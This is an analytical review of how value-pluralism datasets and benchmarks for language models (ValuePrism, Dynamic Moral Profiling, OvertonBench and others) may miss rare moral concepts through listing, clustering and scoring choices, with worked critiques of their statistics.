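Agreement is a poor guide to what a list leaves out, however. For example, one situation is "Aiding a fugitive by providing food or shelter in 1851 Pennsylvania." Congress had passed the Fugitive Slave Act the year before, so this fugitive was very likely escaping from slavery. The paper prints two of GPT-4's items: compassion for people in need, whatever their legal status, and a duty to protect life. Sixteen of 17 liberals and 7 of 17 conservatives agreed with the second. Both items would apply equally to a fugitive bank robber. The rest of the list may have mentioned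 slavery, but a person could agree with every item even if it didn't.

The same 613 people also answered a direct question about whether the list left out any opinion or perspective they had on the action. They reported an omission 30% of the time.

The rate was 29% among heterosexual people compared with 57% among bisexual people, 31% among white people compared with 45% among multiracial people, and 19% among those aged 18 to 24 compared with 58% among those 65 or older. Some of these groups are tiny, with 35 bisexual, 17 multiracial and 14 older participants, and comparing dozens of small groups will turn up some large gaps by chance. Men were more likely than others to report a missing perspective and heterosexual people were less likely, but neither difference remained significant after correcting for the 32 tests run. This doesn't show that all groups were equally well served, because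 with only ten lesbian, eight Native American and two Muslim participants, the tests could have detected only enormous differences.

### Three readings of 0.35%

The most favorable interpretation is that very little was missing. GPT-4 was trained on far more text than any rater had read, and Sorensen and colleagues say it often produced more considerations than they did. A rater who sees seven sensible items about stealing bread may really have nothing to add.

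Another possibility is that the box measured the raters' effort. Approving an item takes one click, while adding one means noticing a gap and putting it into words. Sorensen and colleagues make a similar point when they explain why they used GPT-4, saying that checking a solution is often easier than producing one. The first study cost $4,680 for about 9,000 completed lists, or 52 cents each. Raters earned at least $15 an hour on average, so they can't have spent much more than two minutes on a list. In that time they answered about 14 yes-or-no questions, which left little time to think about what was missing.

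Hermeneutical injustice would predict that the raters lacked the missing concept too. In 1974, someone shown "friendly", "rude" and "no problem" as views of a boss with his arm round his secretary might well have found the list complete. If so, the suggestion rate is lowest where the shared vocabulary has its worst gaps, and a low rate doesn't show that the list is complete.

The 30% figure makes the strong form of the first reading hard to defend. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the second study used different people and asked about their own opinions instead of omissions from a list. But people reported something missing far more often when the researchers asked them directly. Sorensen and colleagues sorted the replies by hand and found that many people said only that a perspective was missing, without naming it, and some just wrote "Yes".

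A bare "Yes" could come from someone in a hurry, or from someone who senses that the list is wrong but can't say how, which is roughly how Fricker describes Wood with her form. Other replies had content but were hard to classify as a value, a right or a duty, such as "Take care of orphan is not wrong". Sorensen and colleagues see these replies as showing a weakness of their framework, since not every perspective fits it. Part of the 30% therefore concerns the format rather than any particular missing concept.

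A fairly inexpensive experiment could distinguish the three readings. One group of raters would write down what matters to them about a situation before seeing the list, so that it couldn't steer them. A second would see the list first, with the optional box, as in the original study. A third would also see the list first, but would have to add something or explain why nothing was missing before continuing. If GPT-4's lists are nearly complete, all three groups will come up with little that the lists lack. If the box mostly measured how much effort raters made, the first and third groups will come up with much more than the second.

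It would also help to test raters with a deliberate omission. The researchers could delete "consent" from the list for the situation in which Leticia kisses Marco when he doesn't agree, and count how many raters notice. If few did, the 0.35% figure would be almost no evidence of completeness.

None of this would detect a concept that the raters themselves lack, because all three groups would leave it out and the lists would look complete. To detect it, the researchers need people who have the concept. They could ask domestic workers to write the considerations for situations in domestic work. They could then explain any that GPT-4 missed to the original raters and ask whether the list should have included them. If raters who hadn't written anything similar said yes, their answers would be evidence for the third reading. This test would still miss a concept that nobody has yet put into words.

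### New concepts or longer lists

In a direct comparison on 200 situations, raters thought Kaleido's lists covered more than GPT-4's. This is surprising because Kaleido learned only from GPT-4's lists, but the length of the lists explains much of the result. The table shows how often raters preferred each system to GPT-4.

| System | Items per list | Preferred for coverage | Preferred for accuracy |
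|---|---|---|---|
| Kaleido, set to be concise | 5.0 | 27.4% | 32.4% |
| GPT-4 (the baseline) | 7.0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Kaleido, smallest version | 8.5 | 53.0% | 37.1% |
| Kaleido, standard version | 8.2 | 65.1% | 58.9% |
| Kaleido, largest version | 8.3 | 71.1% | 62.5% |
| Kaleido without the relevance filter | 11.2 | 81.4% | 64.3% |
| Kaleido, set to be verbose | 11.1 | 86.1% | 69.0% |

Across the eleven systems that Sorensen and colleagues compared with GPT-4, the correlation between the number of items and the preference for coverage is about 0.92. The smallest and largest versions of Kaleido write about the same number of items, yet the largest does much better, so length isn't the only factor. But changing only how many items the standard version kept raised its result from 27% to 86%.

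The accuracy results are odder. Raters were asked which list had fewer mistakes or a higher share of relevant items, yet their preference for Kaleido rose from 58.9% to 64.3% when it ran without the filter that removes irrelevant items. Raters seem to have given credit for length even when judging accuracy. Sorensen and colleagues mention earlier research in which people preferred longer and more varied answers.

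The extra items are most likely ones that GPT-4 had already listed for other situations. Kaleido's list for high-fiving someone because their dog has died includes gratitude, on the grounds that the person might be thankful for everyone's support. Gratitude is a familiar concept and not very relevant here. Because Kaleido writes its items freely, it could produce one that isn't in its training lists. Sorensen and colleagues don't report how often this happens. They could count the unmatched items by comparing the outputs with the dataset, but somebody would then have to read them to see whether any was more than a new wording.

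To guard against padding, Wu and Bodhwani suggest reporting validity, the share of a model's viewpoints that people support, alongside coverage, the share of people's viewpoints that the model expresses. If people support eight viewpoints on a question and a model lists twelve, six of which are among the eight, its coverage is 75% and its validity is 50%. The misplaced gratitude would lower a model's validity, but so would a rare concept that nobody in the reference group had mentioned. Low validity can therefore mean either that a model is padding its lists or that it has listed a relevant concept that the group missed.

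### What became of the lists

*Labels have Human Values* (2026) treats ValuePrism as a collection of subjective judgments grouped by value, and *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) uses it as one source for written descriptions of what a person cares about.

ValuePrism's lists matter most for rare concepts when they are used as a training target. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) train small models to give several perspectives in one answer. They first removed near-duplicates from ValuePrism's lists, which raised the share of samples without redundant perspectives from 48.0% to 90.8%. They then had a language model add perspectives until every situation had at least five. During training, a model earns most of its reward for matching as many perspectives on the list as it can, and some for not repeating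 itself and for keeping to the format.

Fu and colleagues call the items on these lists "human reference perspectives". People wrote the situations and approved a sample of the items, but GPT-4 wrote the items, and another model filled the gaps. A perspective on none of the lists can earn a little credit for being different, but it adds nothing to the coverage score. Omissions that GPT-4 made in the summer of 2023 therefore shape what a model is trained to produce in 2026.

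### Collecting values from conversations

Asking a model to list values shows what it writes on request, but chatbot users mostly ask about other things. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, therefore studied the values that Anthropic's model Claude expresses in ordinary use. They took 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for some subjective judgment. Claude then read each one and named the values its answers expressed, in one to four words each. If a user complained that a job didn't suit them and Claude suggested ways to reshape it, the label might be "personal agency".

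The result was 3,307 different values. Five of them, led by helpfulness and professionalism, made up nearly 24% of all occurrences. Three quarters of the values, including "filial piety", each appeared in less than 0.04% of the conversations, or fewer than about 125.

This inventory comes closer than ValuePrism to the evidence needed to test surfacing, because it records how often a model uses a value without being asked for a list. The check was also better designed. Six reviewers read 80 conversations, thought of the values they would have named, and only then judged whether Claude's labels covered them. They were satisfied in 98.8% of cases, though the sample was small. Whether the user supplied the concept also matters, because in 20.1% of the conversations where a user expressed a value and Claude was supportive, Claude's answer repeated at least one of the user's values.

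Short labels lose a lot, however. Huang and colleagues illustrate their method with a public conversation in which a user asks ChatGPT to prove that currency trading is forbidden in Islam. The reply mentions three concepts from Islamic commercial ethics, *riba* (interest), *gharar* (uncertainty) and *maysir* (gambling, which the reply mistranslates as deceit). Claude labels the reply "epistemic humility", "religious respect", "neutrality" and "deference to expertise". These labels are fair, because Claude's task was to name the values that guided the chatbot, not the ones it reported. But someone who searched the resulting inventory for *riba* would wrongly conclude that the subject had never come up. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that short English keywords may underrepresent perspectives from other cultures.

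The inventory leaves out the rarest values because the system deletes any label that occurs in only one or a few conversations. It does this for a good reason, to protect users' privacy, since a very unusual value might identify the person who was talking. But when a concept is missing from the 3,307 values, outside readers can't tell whether Claude never used it that week or used it only once or twice.

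## Sampling from human value profiles: Dynamic Moral Profiling

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people and language models use different values by comparing the reasons they give when judging the same moral dilemmas. Models relied heavily on a few values. The proposed remedy, Dynamic Moral Profiling, adds a random sample of the values people use to the model's prompt. Its results are probably the clearest published evidence that a pluralistic method can make a model use rare values more. The same four researchers published a peer-reviewed version under the same title in March 2026 (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026), with the same main figures, more detail on the method and some new experiments.

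### Reasons from people and from models

The dilemmas come from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. One person, for example, had refused to pay for a brother's graduate school. Russo and colleagues collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024, along with the verdicts and reasons in the replies. Language models are trained on a lot of Reddit text and might reproduce the original verdicts, so the researchers had GPT-4o-mini retell each story without the forum's style. They kept only the 7.2% of retellings that the model never identified as coming from the forum, which left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments, about 32 each.

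Ten models then judged each dilemma as many times as people had, giving a reason each time. The table shows the ten most common values in people's reasons and in the models' reasons, as a share of all the values mentioned.

| Value | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 22.3% | 5.5% |
| Care | 12.7% | 3.9% |
| Well-being | 10.9% | 2.2% |
| Respect | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Compassion | 6.6% | 4.5% |
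| Harmony | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| Honesty | 4.7% | 3.5% |
| Integrity | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| Justice | 3.6% | 2.2% |
| Responsibility | 3.2% | not in the top ten |
| Freedom | not in the top ten | 2.1% |
| Top ten together | 81.6% | 35.2% |

Nine of the top ten values are the same for people and models, so models don't favour unusual values. Models use the popular values far more than people do. The 50 values outside the top ten make up 64.8% of people's mentions and 18.4% of the models'.

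Some of this gap may come from the study's setup. The commenters read the original posts, while the models read retellings. In a check with 100 participants, readers of the retellings gave the usual answer to questions about the plot 86 to 92% of the time, but a retelling can keep the plot and lose a detail that mattered to a commenter. For example, a commenter who brings up punctuality may be reacting to exactly how late a guest was. The prompt also told models to be impartial and concise, which Reddit commenters are not. Still, these differences seem unlikely to explain a 46-point gap.

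Russo and colleagues also list the values that models underuse most. Inclusivity comes first, and people reportedly use it 41% more often than models do. That figure is hard to reconcile with the table, which implies that, overall, people mention the values outside the models' top ten about 3.5 times as often as models do. Perhaps the 41% is based on raw counts instead of shares. The size of these differences is therefore unclear.

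### How 3,783 expressions became 60 values

All these percentages depend on the method's categories, a list of 60 values. The list comes from the commenters' reasons rather than a questionnaire or a theory, which is promising for a rare concept because commenters can write whatever they like.

One of the published dilemmas illustrates what might happen to such a concept on the way to the list. A woman injured in a car accident can no longer keep up with the housework. Her husband, a doctor, doesn't help, complains about the mess, withholds money and threatens to leave. Someone might reply, to use an invented example, "He's using money to keep you under his thumb." That reply describes one spouse's power over the other, much as Carmita Wood's complaint concerned power at work.

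First, Kaleido, which was trained on GPT-4's lists, extracts the values from the reply. It might return "autonomy" or "financial security", and either label would rename the idea before it is counted. Russo and colleagues also limited Kaleido's output to values, leaving out rights and duties, so a right not to be controlled could reach the list only as a similar value.

Extraction produced 3,783 different expressions. Many were variants of one another, such as "emotional well-being of Michael" and "emotional well-being of your brother", and had to be merged. An embedding model turned each expression into a list of numbers, so that expressions with similar meanings had similar lists. A clustering program then started with each expression as its own group and repeatedly joined the closest groups until 73 were left.

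The groups were not well separated. A common measure of separation is the silhouette score, which for a single expression is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here *a* is an expression's average distance from the other members of its group, and *b* is its average distance from the members of the nearest other group. A score near 1 means that the expression clearly belongs in its group, and a score near 0 means that it would fit about as well in the nearest other group. The average was 0.09, the score of an expression at a distance of 0.91 from its own group and 1.00 from the next. If Kaleido had returned "freedom from financial control", the expression might have ended up in a group about freedom or one about money, and either group would have left out half of its meaning.

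GPT-4o-mini then named each group. The later version adds that the model also removed redundant entries and moved expressions to groups with more suitable labels. A label has to describe most of its group, so it doesn't reflect unusual members.

Finally, five student research assistants reviewed the groups. They could merge or split groups, move single expressions and remove incoherent ones. This was the best chance to recover a lost concept, since a person could see the original words and give them their own group. But Russo and colleagues estimated in their published instructions that the task would take 30 to 45 minutes. Reading all 3,783 expressions in 45 minutes would require reading 1.4 every second, so the assistants must have worked mainly from the labels. Four of the five arrived at the same 60 values. The expressions could be sorted in so many ways that these four probably agreed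 because they followed the labels.

The published list has separate entries for punctuality and respect for time, but none for trust, dignity or consent. Trust must come up often on a forum about quarrels between friends and spouses, so it was presumably merged into honesty or loyalty. The list may also be incomplete, since its 59 names leave out honesty and four other values that appear in the results. If a concept as familiar as trust can disappear through merging, an unfamiliar one could easily disappear too.

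*Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) made a similar list from 5,728 dilemmas on Reddit's advice forums. GPT-4o named one core value behind each option, giving 2,288 values, and rounds of clustering and renaming reduced these to 175, then 33, then 4. A formula sets the number of groups in advance, so each round keeps roughly one in eight, however many distinct ideas there are. The paper compared models only on the final four categories, and found that the models put exploration and growth ahead of benevolence and connection. Comparing only four categories can't show whether a model uses any particular rare concept.

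### Putting a profile into the prompt

Dynamic Moral Profiling starts by counting how often each of the 60 values appears in people's reasons. The resulting shares form the base distribution, G₀. Because people use different values for different subjects, each topic *t* also gets its own distribution:

Gₜ ~ Dirichlet(α × G₀), with α = 10

A Dirichlet distribution generates random lists of shares, here 60 shares that add up to 1, and the average over many draws is G₀. The concentration α controls how far a single draw tends to stray from that average. For a value whose share in G₀ is *g*, the standard deviation is √(g(1 − g) / (α + 1)). Autonomy has a share of 5.5% in G₀, so with α at 10 its standard deviation is 6.9 percentage points, which lets its share vary a lot from topic to topic.

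For each human judgment of a dilemma, the program samples a profile from the topic's distribution. A profile is a short set of weighted values, for example the three most salient. The prompt describes the model as having a personal moral profile of 60 values, each scored from 0 (no relevance) to 1 (utmost importance), and says that its judgment should be "guided entirely by this profile". The model then gives a verdict and a reason. It answers each dilemma about 32 times, once per sampled profile, as if each answer came from a person with different values.

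It is unclear where the topic distributions come from. Russo and colleagues write that they "fit" them, but the formula describes a random draw that does not depend on what people wrote about the topic.

The difference matters for rare values. If the distributions are fitted in the standard way, a value's share in a topic is

(α × g + n) / (α + N)

where *n* is how often people mention the value in that topic and *N* is the number of all value mentions there. Suppose animal welfare has a share of 0.1% overall but accounts for 20 of 2,000 mentions in dilemmas about pets. Its share there would be 20.01 / 2,010, or about 1%, so the model would hear about it where it is relevant. If the distributions are only drawn, animal welfare would get a share of less than one in a million in about nine topics out of ten, and a noticeable share in a few topics chosen by chance.

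The later version reports an experiment that varied α, but the results don't settle the question. Russo and colleagues tried five values, each with ten random seeds, and measured how far the model's verdicts were from people's. The gap was 18.2 percentage points at α = 1, 13.7 at 5, 8.0 at 10, 11.6 at 20 and 14.2 at 50.

Neither reading explains these numbers well. In a standard fit, α works like a small number of extra mentions added to the real ones. Even with 50 topics, the average topic would have over 1,000 judgments, so it should hardly matter whether α is 1 or 50. With a pure draw, a larger α brings every topic closer to people's overall shares. The draw has no topic information to lose, so it's hard to see why 50 should do worse than 10.

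### What the profiles changed

The table compares the models' usual answers with those given under a profile. The gap in verdicts is the difference between the share of people who call the behaviour acceptable and the share of model answers that do. Its starting figure uses the pooled answers of all the models, because pooling did better than any single model. Entropy measures how evenly mentions of values are spread for a dilemma, from 0 if every reason mentions the same value to 1 if the mentions are spread as evenly as possible.

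| Measure | Without profiles | With profiles | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap in verdicts | 22 points | 8 points | not applicable |
| Share of the ten commonest values | 81.6% | 51.3% | 35.2% |
| Entropy of values | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

The share of the top ten values moved about two thirds of the way towards the human figure. Values that rank below 30th among people had been nearly absent from the models' reasons, and these also came up more often. Russo and colleagues found a somewhat smaller effect on 300 further dilemmas from the same forum. The gap in verdicts fell from 24 to 11 points, and entropy rose from 0.47 to 0.50, compared with 0.55 for people.

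The model mentions these values because the prompt has just named them, which means that the values were latent rather than absent. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that the model might also have kept its old verdicts and merely cited new values to justify them. The change in the verdicts is some evidence that it did more than this.

That change could also have come simply from making the models' answers more varied. When people are divided, models tend to repeat the same verdict, so any prompt that makes them vary could bring them closer to people. The gap did fall most in the most divided dilemmas, from 31 points to 5. But two comparisons count against this explanation. Giving models an age and gender to imitate left a gap of 27 to 29 points. Profiles built from the six broad categories of Moral Foundations Theory, which describes moral judgment in terms such as care, loyalty and purity,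 also brought no improvement over the pooled models.

A better comparison would use the same 60 values with their weights shuffled. If those profiles worked just as well, the improvement would come from variety rather than from people's actual priorities. Nobody has reported this test. The researchers also don't name the model that received the profiles. They didn't check whether it applied the rare values sensibly, so an irrelevant mention of a value, such as punctuality when nobody was late, would still count as a gain in diversity.

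Russo and colleagues think their 60 values worked better than the six broad categories because they are more specific. If so, a list of several hundred might work better still, and fewer concepts would disappear in the merging.

### Rare values and unlisted ones

Even with the profiles, a rare value doesn't come up often. If each of the 32 profiles for a dilemma contains three independently drawn values, there are 96 draws, and a value's weight in the topic distribution determines how often it appears.

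| Weight of the value | Expected appearances per dilemma | Chance that a single answer's profile contains it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.055 (autonomy, overall) | 5.3 | 16% |
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 3% |
| 0.001 | 0.096 | 0.3% |
| 0 | 0 | 0% |

A value with a weight of 0.001 appears about once in ten dilemmas, or about 155 times across the dataset, which is enough for a researcher to notice. But someone who asks the model one question has about a 1 in 330 chance of getting a profile that includes it. That chance is even lower if the program draws a larger sample and keeps the three heaviest values, instead of drawing only three.

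Since most people read only one answer, Russo and colleagues also tested a version that merges several profiles into a single reply, following the idea of Overton pluralism. A hundred people each compared five merged replies with ordinary ones. They rated the merged replies as reflecting more perspectives (4.46 versus 4.11 on a seven-point scale) and preferred them overall in 51.6% of comparisons. Russo and colleagues report that preference as statistically significant. That is doubtful, because 51.6% of 500 comparisons is 258, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time. The participants didn't judge whether any particular rare value appeared in the reply.

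A concept that is not on the list has no weight, so no number of samples will produce it. The prompt may even discourage it. Without a profile, a model might have told the injured woman that her husband was using money to control her, but it has less reason to say so when it lets 60 listed values guide it "entirely".

The experiments show that listed values that were nearly absent can return, and that they do so in written reasons rather than ticked boxes. This is still reweighting, though an unusually large amount. The experiments don't test whether the model used unlisted concepts more or less often.

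The 300 new dilemmas would have been a good way to test this. Readers could have noted every consideration in the human replies that fitted none of the 60 values, then looked for those considerations in the model's answers with and without profiles. For a case like the injured woman's, some of the readers should have lived through financial abuse or dealt with it in their work.

### One forum and ten older models

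The base distribution records the values of people who judge strangers' quarrels on an English-language forum. Russo and colleagues say it probably reflects Western, Anglo-American norms, and suggest that annotators from other cultures could help revise the list. But revising the list wouldn't be enough, because if someone added the Akan concept *sunsum*, its weight would be close to zero as long as the weights came from this forum.

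The ten models, including GPT-4o-mini, o1, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, date from 2024 or January 2025. The later version of the paper adds no newer ones, so the 81.6% figure does not cover current models.

More recent comparisons suggest that models still draw on a somewhat narrower range of values than people do, though most of these comparisons use short lists of values. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) sorts the alternatives that people and models propose into 16 classes of value. In dilemmas where the model acts as an adviser, protection and justice together account for 40.0% of people's alternatives and 45.4% of GPT-5's, a much smaller difference than on Reddit. Adaptability accounts for 6.0% of people's alternatives, 2.7% of Claude 4.5's and none of GPT-5's.

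*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports that ten models made almost identical value choices across 3,000 real-world dilemmas, with correlations of at least 0.99 between every pair. The models' choices also correlated at 0.99 with people's, although individual people varied much more than the models did. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) describes each person or model by ten numbers and finds the models clustered at the edge of the human range. These studies show that models vary little, but ten or sixteen categories are too few to show which rare concepts are missing.

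*Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (Majer, Šnajder and Tutek, 2026) groups similar sentences from 1,000 human reviews of the same book instead of using a ready-made list. It then checks which groups appear in reviews written by models, including small versions of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5. Some models and prompts came close to covering all the groups, but rarer groups were still underrepresented. Book reviews are only loosely related to moral judgments. The program also sets aside sentences that fit no group, so an objection raised by only one reader in a thousand is lost before the comparison begins.

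## Measuring which viewpoints a model leaves out: OvertonBench and other coverage tests

A comparison between models and people can reveal a missing viewpoint only if the researchers' reference list includes it. The list matters most for Overton pluralism, in which a model should present every reasonable answer to a question, because someone has to decide which answers are reasonable. Several recent tests measure how much of such a list a model covers, and they differ mainly in how researchers build the list.

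### Deciding which answers are reasonable

Sorensen and colleagues consider an answer reasonable if some evidence or a significant share of the population supports it. The term "Overton pluralism" comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that people find acceptable in public life at a given time. Fu and colleagues write the window as W(t), where *t* is time, because it moves as norms change.

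This definition is circular for a new moral concept. In 1974 the window for the secretary's question about her boss contained "he is flirting" and "he has bad manners", and a model that gave both answers would have counted as perfectly pluralistic. "He is abusing his power over her job" lay outside the window despite the evidence for it, because hardly anyone had proposed it, so the test would not have counted leaving it out as a mistake. Some years later the same model would have failed the same test, but only because activists had moved the window. Developers can use this kind of test to find out whether a model has fallen behind public discussion, but not whether public discussion is missing something.

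One possible reply is that researchers don't need to fix the set of answers in advance, because they can ask people what they think, in their own words, and use whatever they say. A concept then needs only one person to express it, not a significant share of the population. This would still miss a concept that nobody has put into words, but it would include what Mabel Lincoln said, as long as the researchers asked someone like her and kept her answer.

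### How OvertonBench works

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) took this approach with OvertonBench, a test of 60 questions. Fifteen concern American political disputes such as tariffs and the death penalty, and 45 concern everyday values, such as whether children should look after their parents in old age.

The researchers recruited 1,208 people in the United States, matched to the census by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each person answered three questions, so about 60 people answered each one. For every question, a participant did three things:

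1. They wrote their own view in 75 to 300 characters.
2. They read answers from eight language models and rated how well each represented their perspective, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("fully").
3. They voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements by other participants.

A clustering program then grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. A model covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating of its answer is at least 4. For a question *x* with a set of viewpoints W(x), the score is

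Coverage = (number of viewpoints in W(x) that the answer covers) / (number of viewpoints in W(x))

The OvertonScore is the average over all questions. A second version weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it, so leaving out a rare view lowers the score less.

Scoring a single answer suits current chatbots, since *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* argues that post-training moves models towards longer answers that combine several views.

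The design avoids some of the problems with Dynamic Moral Profiling and ValuePrism. No language model renames what people wrote, because the program uses only their votes. Participants write their views before they see any model's answer, so the answers can't influence what they write. Most importantly, only the people who hold a view judge whether the model represented it, so a rater who thinks the boss was flirting doesn't judge whether the answer represented the view that he was abusing his power.

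Voting could also help a rare concept in a way that writing alone cannot, because someone may be unable to say what is wrong with her boss's behaviour but agree at once when she reads another person's statement about it. Something similar may have happened when women compared their stories at the speak-out after Carmita Wood's case. If one participant wrote a statement and twenty others agreed with it, the votes would show that the idea made sense to many more people than had thought of it. Poole-Dayan and colleagues have published their data, so researchers could look for such statements.

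However, the way the questions were chosen works against rare concepts. For the political part, the researchers ran a pilot study and removed questions that nearly everyone agreed on or that few people thought important. That makes sense for a test of disagreement, but in 1974 nearly everyone in such a pilot might have agreed that the boss had done nothing serious, and the secretary's question would have been removed.

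### What the scores mean

The table gives the scores after a statistical adjustment for the difficulty of the questions.

| Model | OvertonScore | Weighted by number of people |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.530 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.404 | 0.440 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.397 | 0.519 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.397 | 0.492 |
| o4-mini | 0.393 | 0.486 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.387 | 0.442 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.384 | 0.484 |
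| Gemma 3 27B | 0.350 | 0.429 |
| All eight models' answers pooled | 0.687 | 0.768 |

Most of the differences between models are small enough to be due to chance, and all eight models are now old. The ranking also depends on the subject. OpenAI's o4-mini did best on the political questions and worse than average on the others, while DeepSeek V3 did the reverse.

The benchmark can't distinguish a view that a model left out from one that it mentioned too briefly or too neutrally, so the scores don't quite show that these models omit about 60% of viewpoints. On gun control, for example, seven of the eight models were scored as covering none of the six viewpoints, not even the wish for stricter laws, which about 61% of participants held. The models probably did mention stricter laws, since it is hard to discuss gun control without them. But they probably gave the opposing arguments too, and participants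 who wanted stricter laws didn't feel that such an answer "mostly" represented them.

Many of the "viewpoints" also belong to a single person. About 61 people answered the question on gay conversion therapy, and the program divided them into 13 groups. Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered two groups containing 82% of the participants (50 people). That leaves 11 people for the other 11 groups, so each must have contained one person. The paper's figures for the death penalty also imply at least four groups of one, although Poole-Dayan and colleagues call tiny groups rare.

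This gives rare views more weight than the definition of "reasonable" does, which requires a view to be held by a significant share of the population. If someone like Lincoln had a group to herself, her view would count as much as the majority's, but so would the view of a person who voted carelessly. The score alone can't distinguish the two, so someone would have to read what the people in these groups wrote.

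Whether a lone person forms a group depends partly on the program's settings. The researchers tried minimum group sizes of one, three and five, along with other settings, and for each question kept the combination that separated the groups most clearly. This is a reasonable way to find clear groups, but it doesn't assess whether a lone dissenter's view has merit. The number of viewpoints ranges from 3 on transgender rights to 19 on firing government workers, and some of that difference may come from the settings.

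Recruiting 1,208 people for every new model is expensive, so the researchers also had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, predict the ratings on the political questions. Its prompt contained what a participant had written and how they had rated other answers. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average, compared with 0.70 for averaging the person's other ratings.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the human and automated scores, but they replaced the human ratings for only one model at a time, so seven of the eight scores in each comparison were still human. If all eight scores come from the automated judge, the published figures give a rank correlation of only about 0.26, mainly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked seventh on the human scores and first on the automated ones.

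That makes the scores for newer models (0.348 for Grok 4, 0.327 for GPT-5.1 and 0.188 for Gemini 3 Pro) hard to trust, since they come from the judge alone. Wu and Bodhwani advise checking automated judges against people, particularly on perspectives unfamiliar to the judge. Rare moral concepts are very likely to be unfamiliar to it.

### A viewpoint held by two people in a hundred

A rare view can also disappear inside a larger group. In an invented example, 100 people in 1974 give their opinion of a boss who keeps putting his arm round his secretary. Sixty think he is being friendly and 38 think he is being rude. The other two think he is taking advantage of the fact that she can't afford to lose her job.

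A model answers that some people would see this as friendly and others as rude. The first two groups each rate the answer 4.3 on average, and the last two people rate it 1. The table shows the results if the program keeps those two people separate and if it groups them with the people who said "rude".

| Grouping | Viewpoints | Average ratings | Score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people kept separate | 3 | 4.3, 4.3 and 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
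| Two people merged with "rude" | 2 | 4.3 and 4.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

After the merger, the model has a perfect score, although its unchanged answer still leaves out the boss's power. A developer who added that point would not raise the score. The merged group could contain three people with the omitted view out of 41 and still count as covered, because its average would be just above 4. Keeping the two people separate solves the problem for the main score, but the weighted score hardly changes either way.

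The votes could easily produce this merger. Like the 38, the two people agree that the boss is rude and disagree that he is friendly. Only a statement about the secretary's dependence on her job could separate them from the 38, and the program compares two people only on statements that both have voted on. If everyone votes on 10 of 100 statements at random, the chance that two people have both voted on a given statement is 1%.

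In the real benchmark, such a view might not enter the data. Sixty people answer each question, so a view held by 2% of the population has about a 30% chance of being absent from the sample. For a view held by 0.2%, the chance is about 89%.

### Training a model to cover the list

A score can also serve as a training target. Fu and colleagues trained their small models by reinforcement learning, in which a program gives each of a model's answers a reward and then makes answers with higher rewards more likely.

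For each situation, the model writes a group of answers. Every answer contains a list of perspectives in a fixed format, followed by a summary for the reader. The reward for an answer *a* is

R(a) = α₁ × coverage + α₂ × uniqueness + format

Coverage is the share of reference perspectives that the answer matches. Uniqueness is the number of distinct perspectives in the answer divided by the total number it lists, so repetition lowers it. α₁ and α₂ set the weights of coverage and uniqueness, and the format part is worth at most 0.2. The program compares each answer's reward with the group's average and makes answers above the average more likely.

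The program measures how similar in meaning each of the model's perspectives is to each reference perspective. Two perspectives match if each is the other's closest match and their similarity is above a threshold. The program then removes both from the comparison, so a model can't get credit twice by rephrasing the same idea.

The reference perspectives are those listed in ValuePrism. Whether an unlisted perspective can earn any reward depends on what else the answer contains.

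| Answer | Coverage | Uniqueness |
|---|---|---|
| Four listed perspectives | 4/5 | 4/4 |
| The same four, plus an unlisted one | 4/5 | 5/5 |
| Three listed perspectives and an unlisted one | 3/5 | 4/4 |

Adding an unlisted perspective to an answer without repetition changes neither number. If the answer is already repetitive, the addition helps slightly because it raises the share of items that are distinct. If the unlisted perspective replaces a listed one, the reward falls, and training will tend to make that answer less likely. Training on this reward therefore doesn't discourage adding a rare concept to the listed perspectives, but doesn't encourage it either.

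An unlisted perspective might also count toward coverage if it resembles a listed one. A sentence about the boss's power over the secretary could be similar enough to a listed duty to respect employees to count as a match. But if the answer also contains an ordinary sentence about respect, that sentence will probably be the better match and be counted instead.

Training raised a 3-billion-parameter model's average score for expressing the listed perspectives from 16.6 to 46.7 on 2,000 test situations. An untrained model told to give several perspectives scored 27.2. Because the test lists were prepared in the same way as the training lists, this mainly shows that the model learned to cover what GPT-4 would have listed. Fu and colleagues also report good results on OvertonBench, which is better evidence because its viewpoints come from people.

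### Opinions from Reddit threads

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) takes its reference set from about 1,200 Reddit threads in forums on economics, politics and personal conflicts. Its method, PluralEval, splits the comments into single opinions, groups similar ones and summarises each group. A language model then judges whether a chatbot's answer expresses each summary.

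People wrote these comments for each other rather than for a study, and without a length limit. A rare concept is more likely to appear in them than in 300 characters written for a survey. But it can still be lost in the grouping or the summary, and the judge then has to recognise that it is missing.

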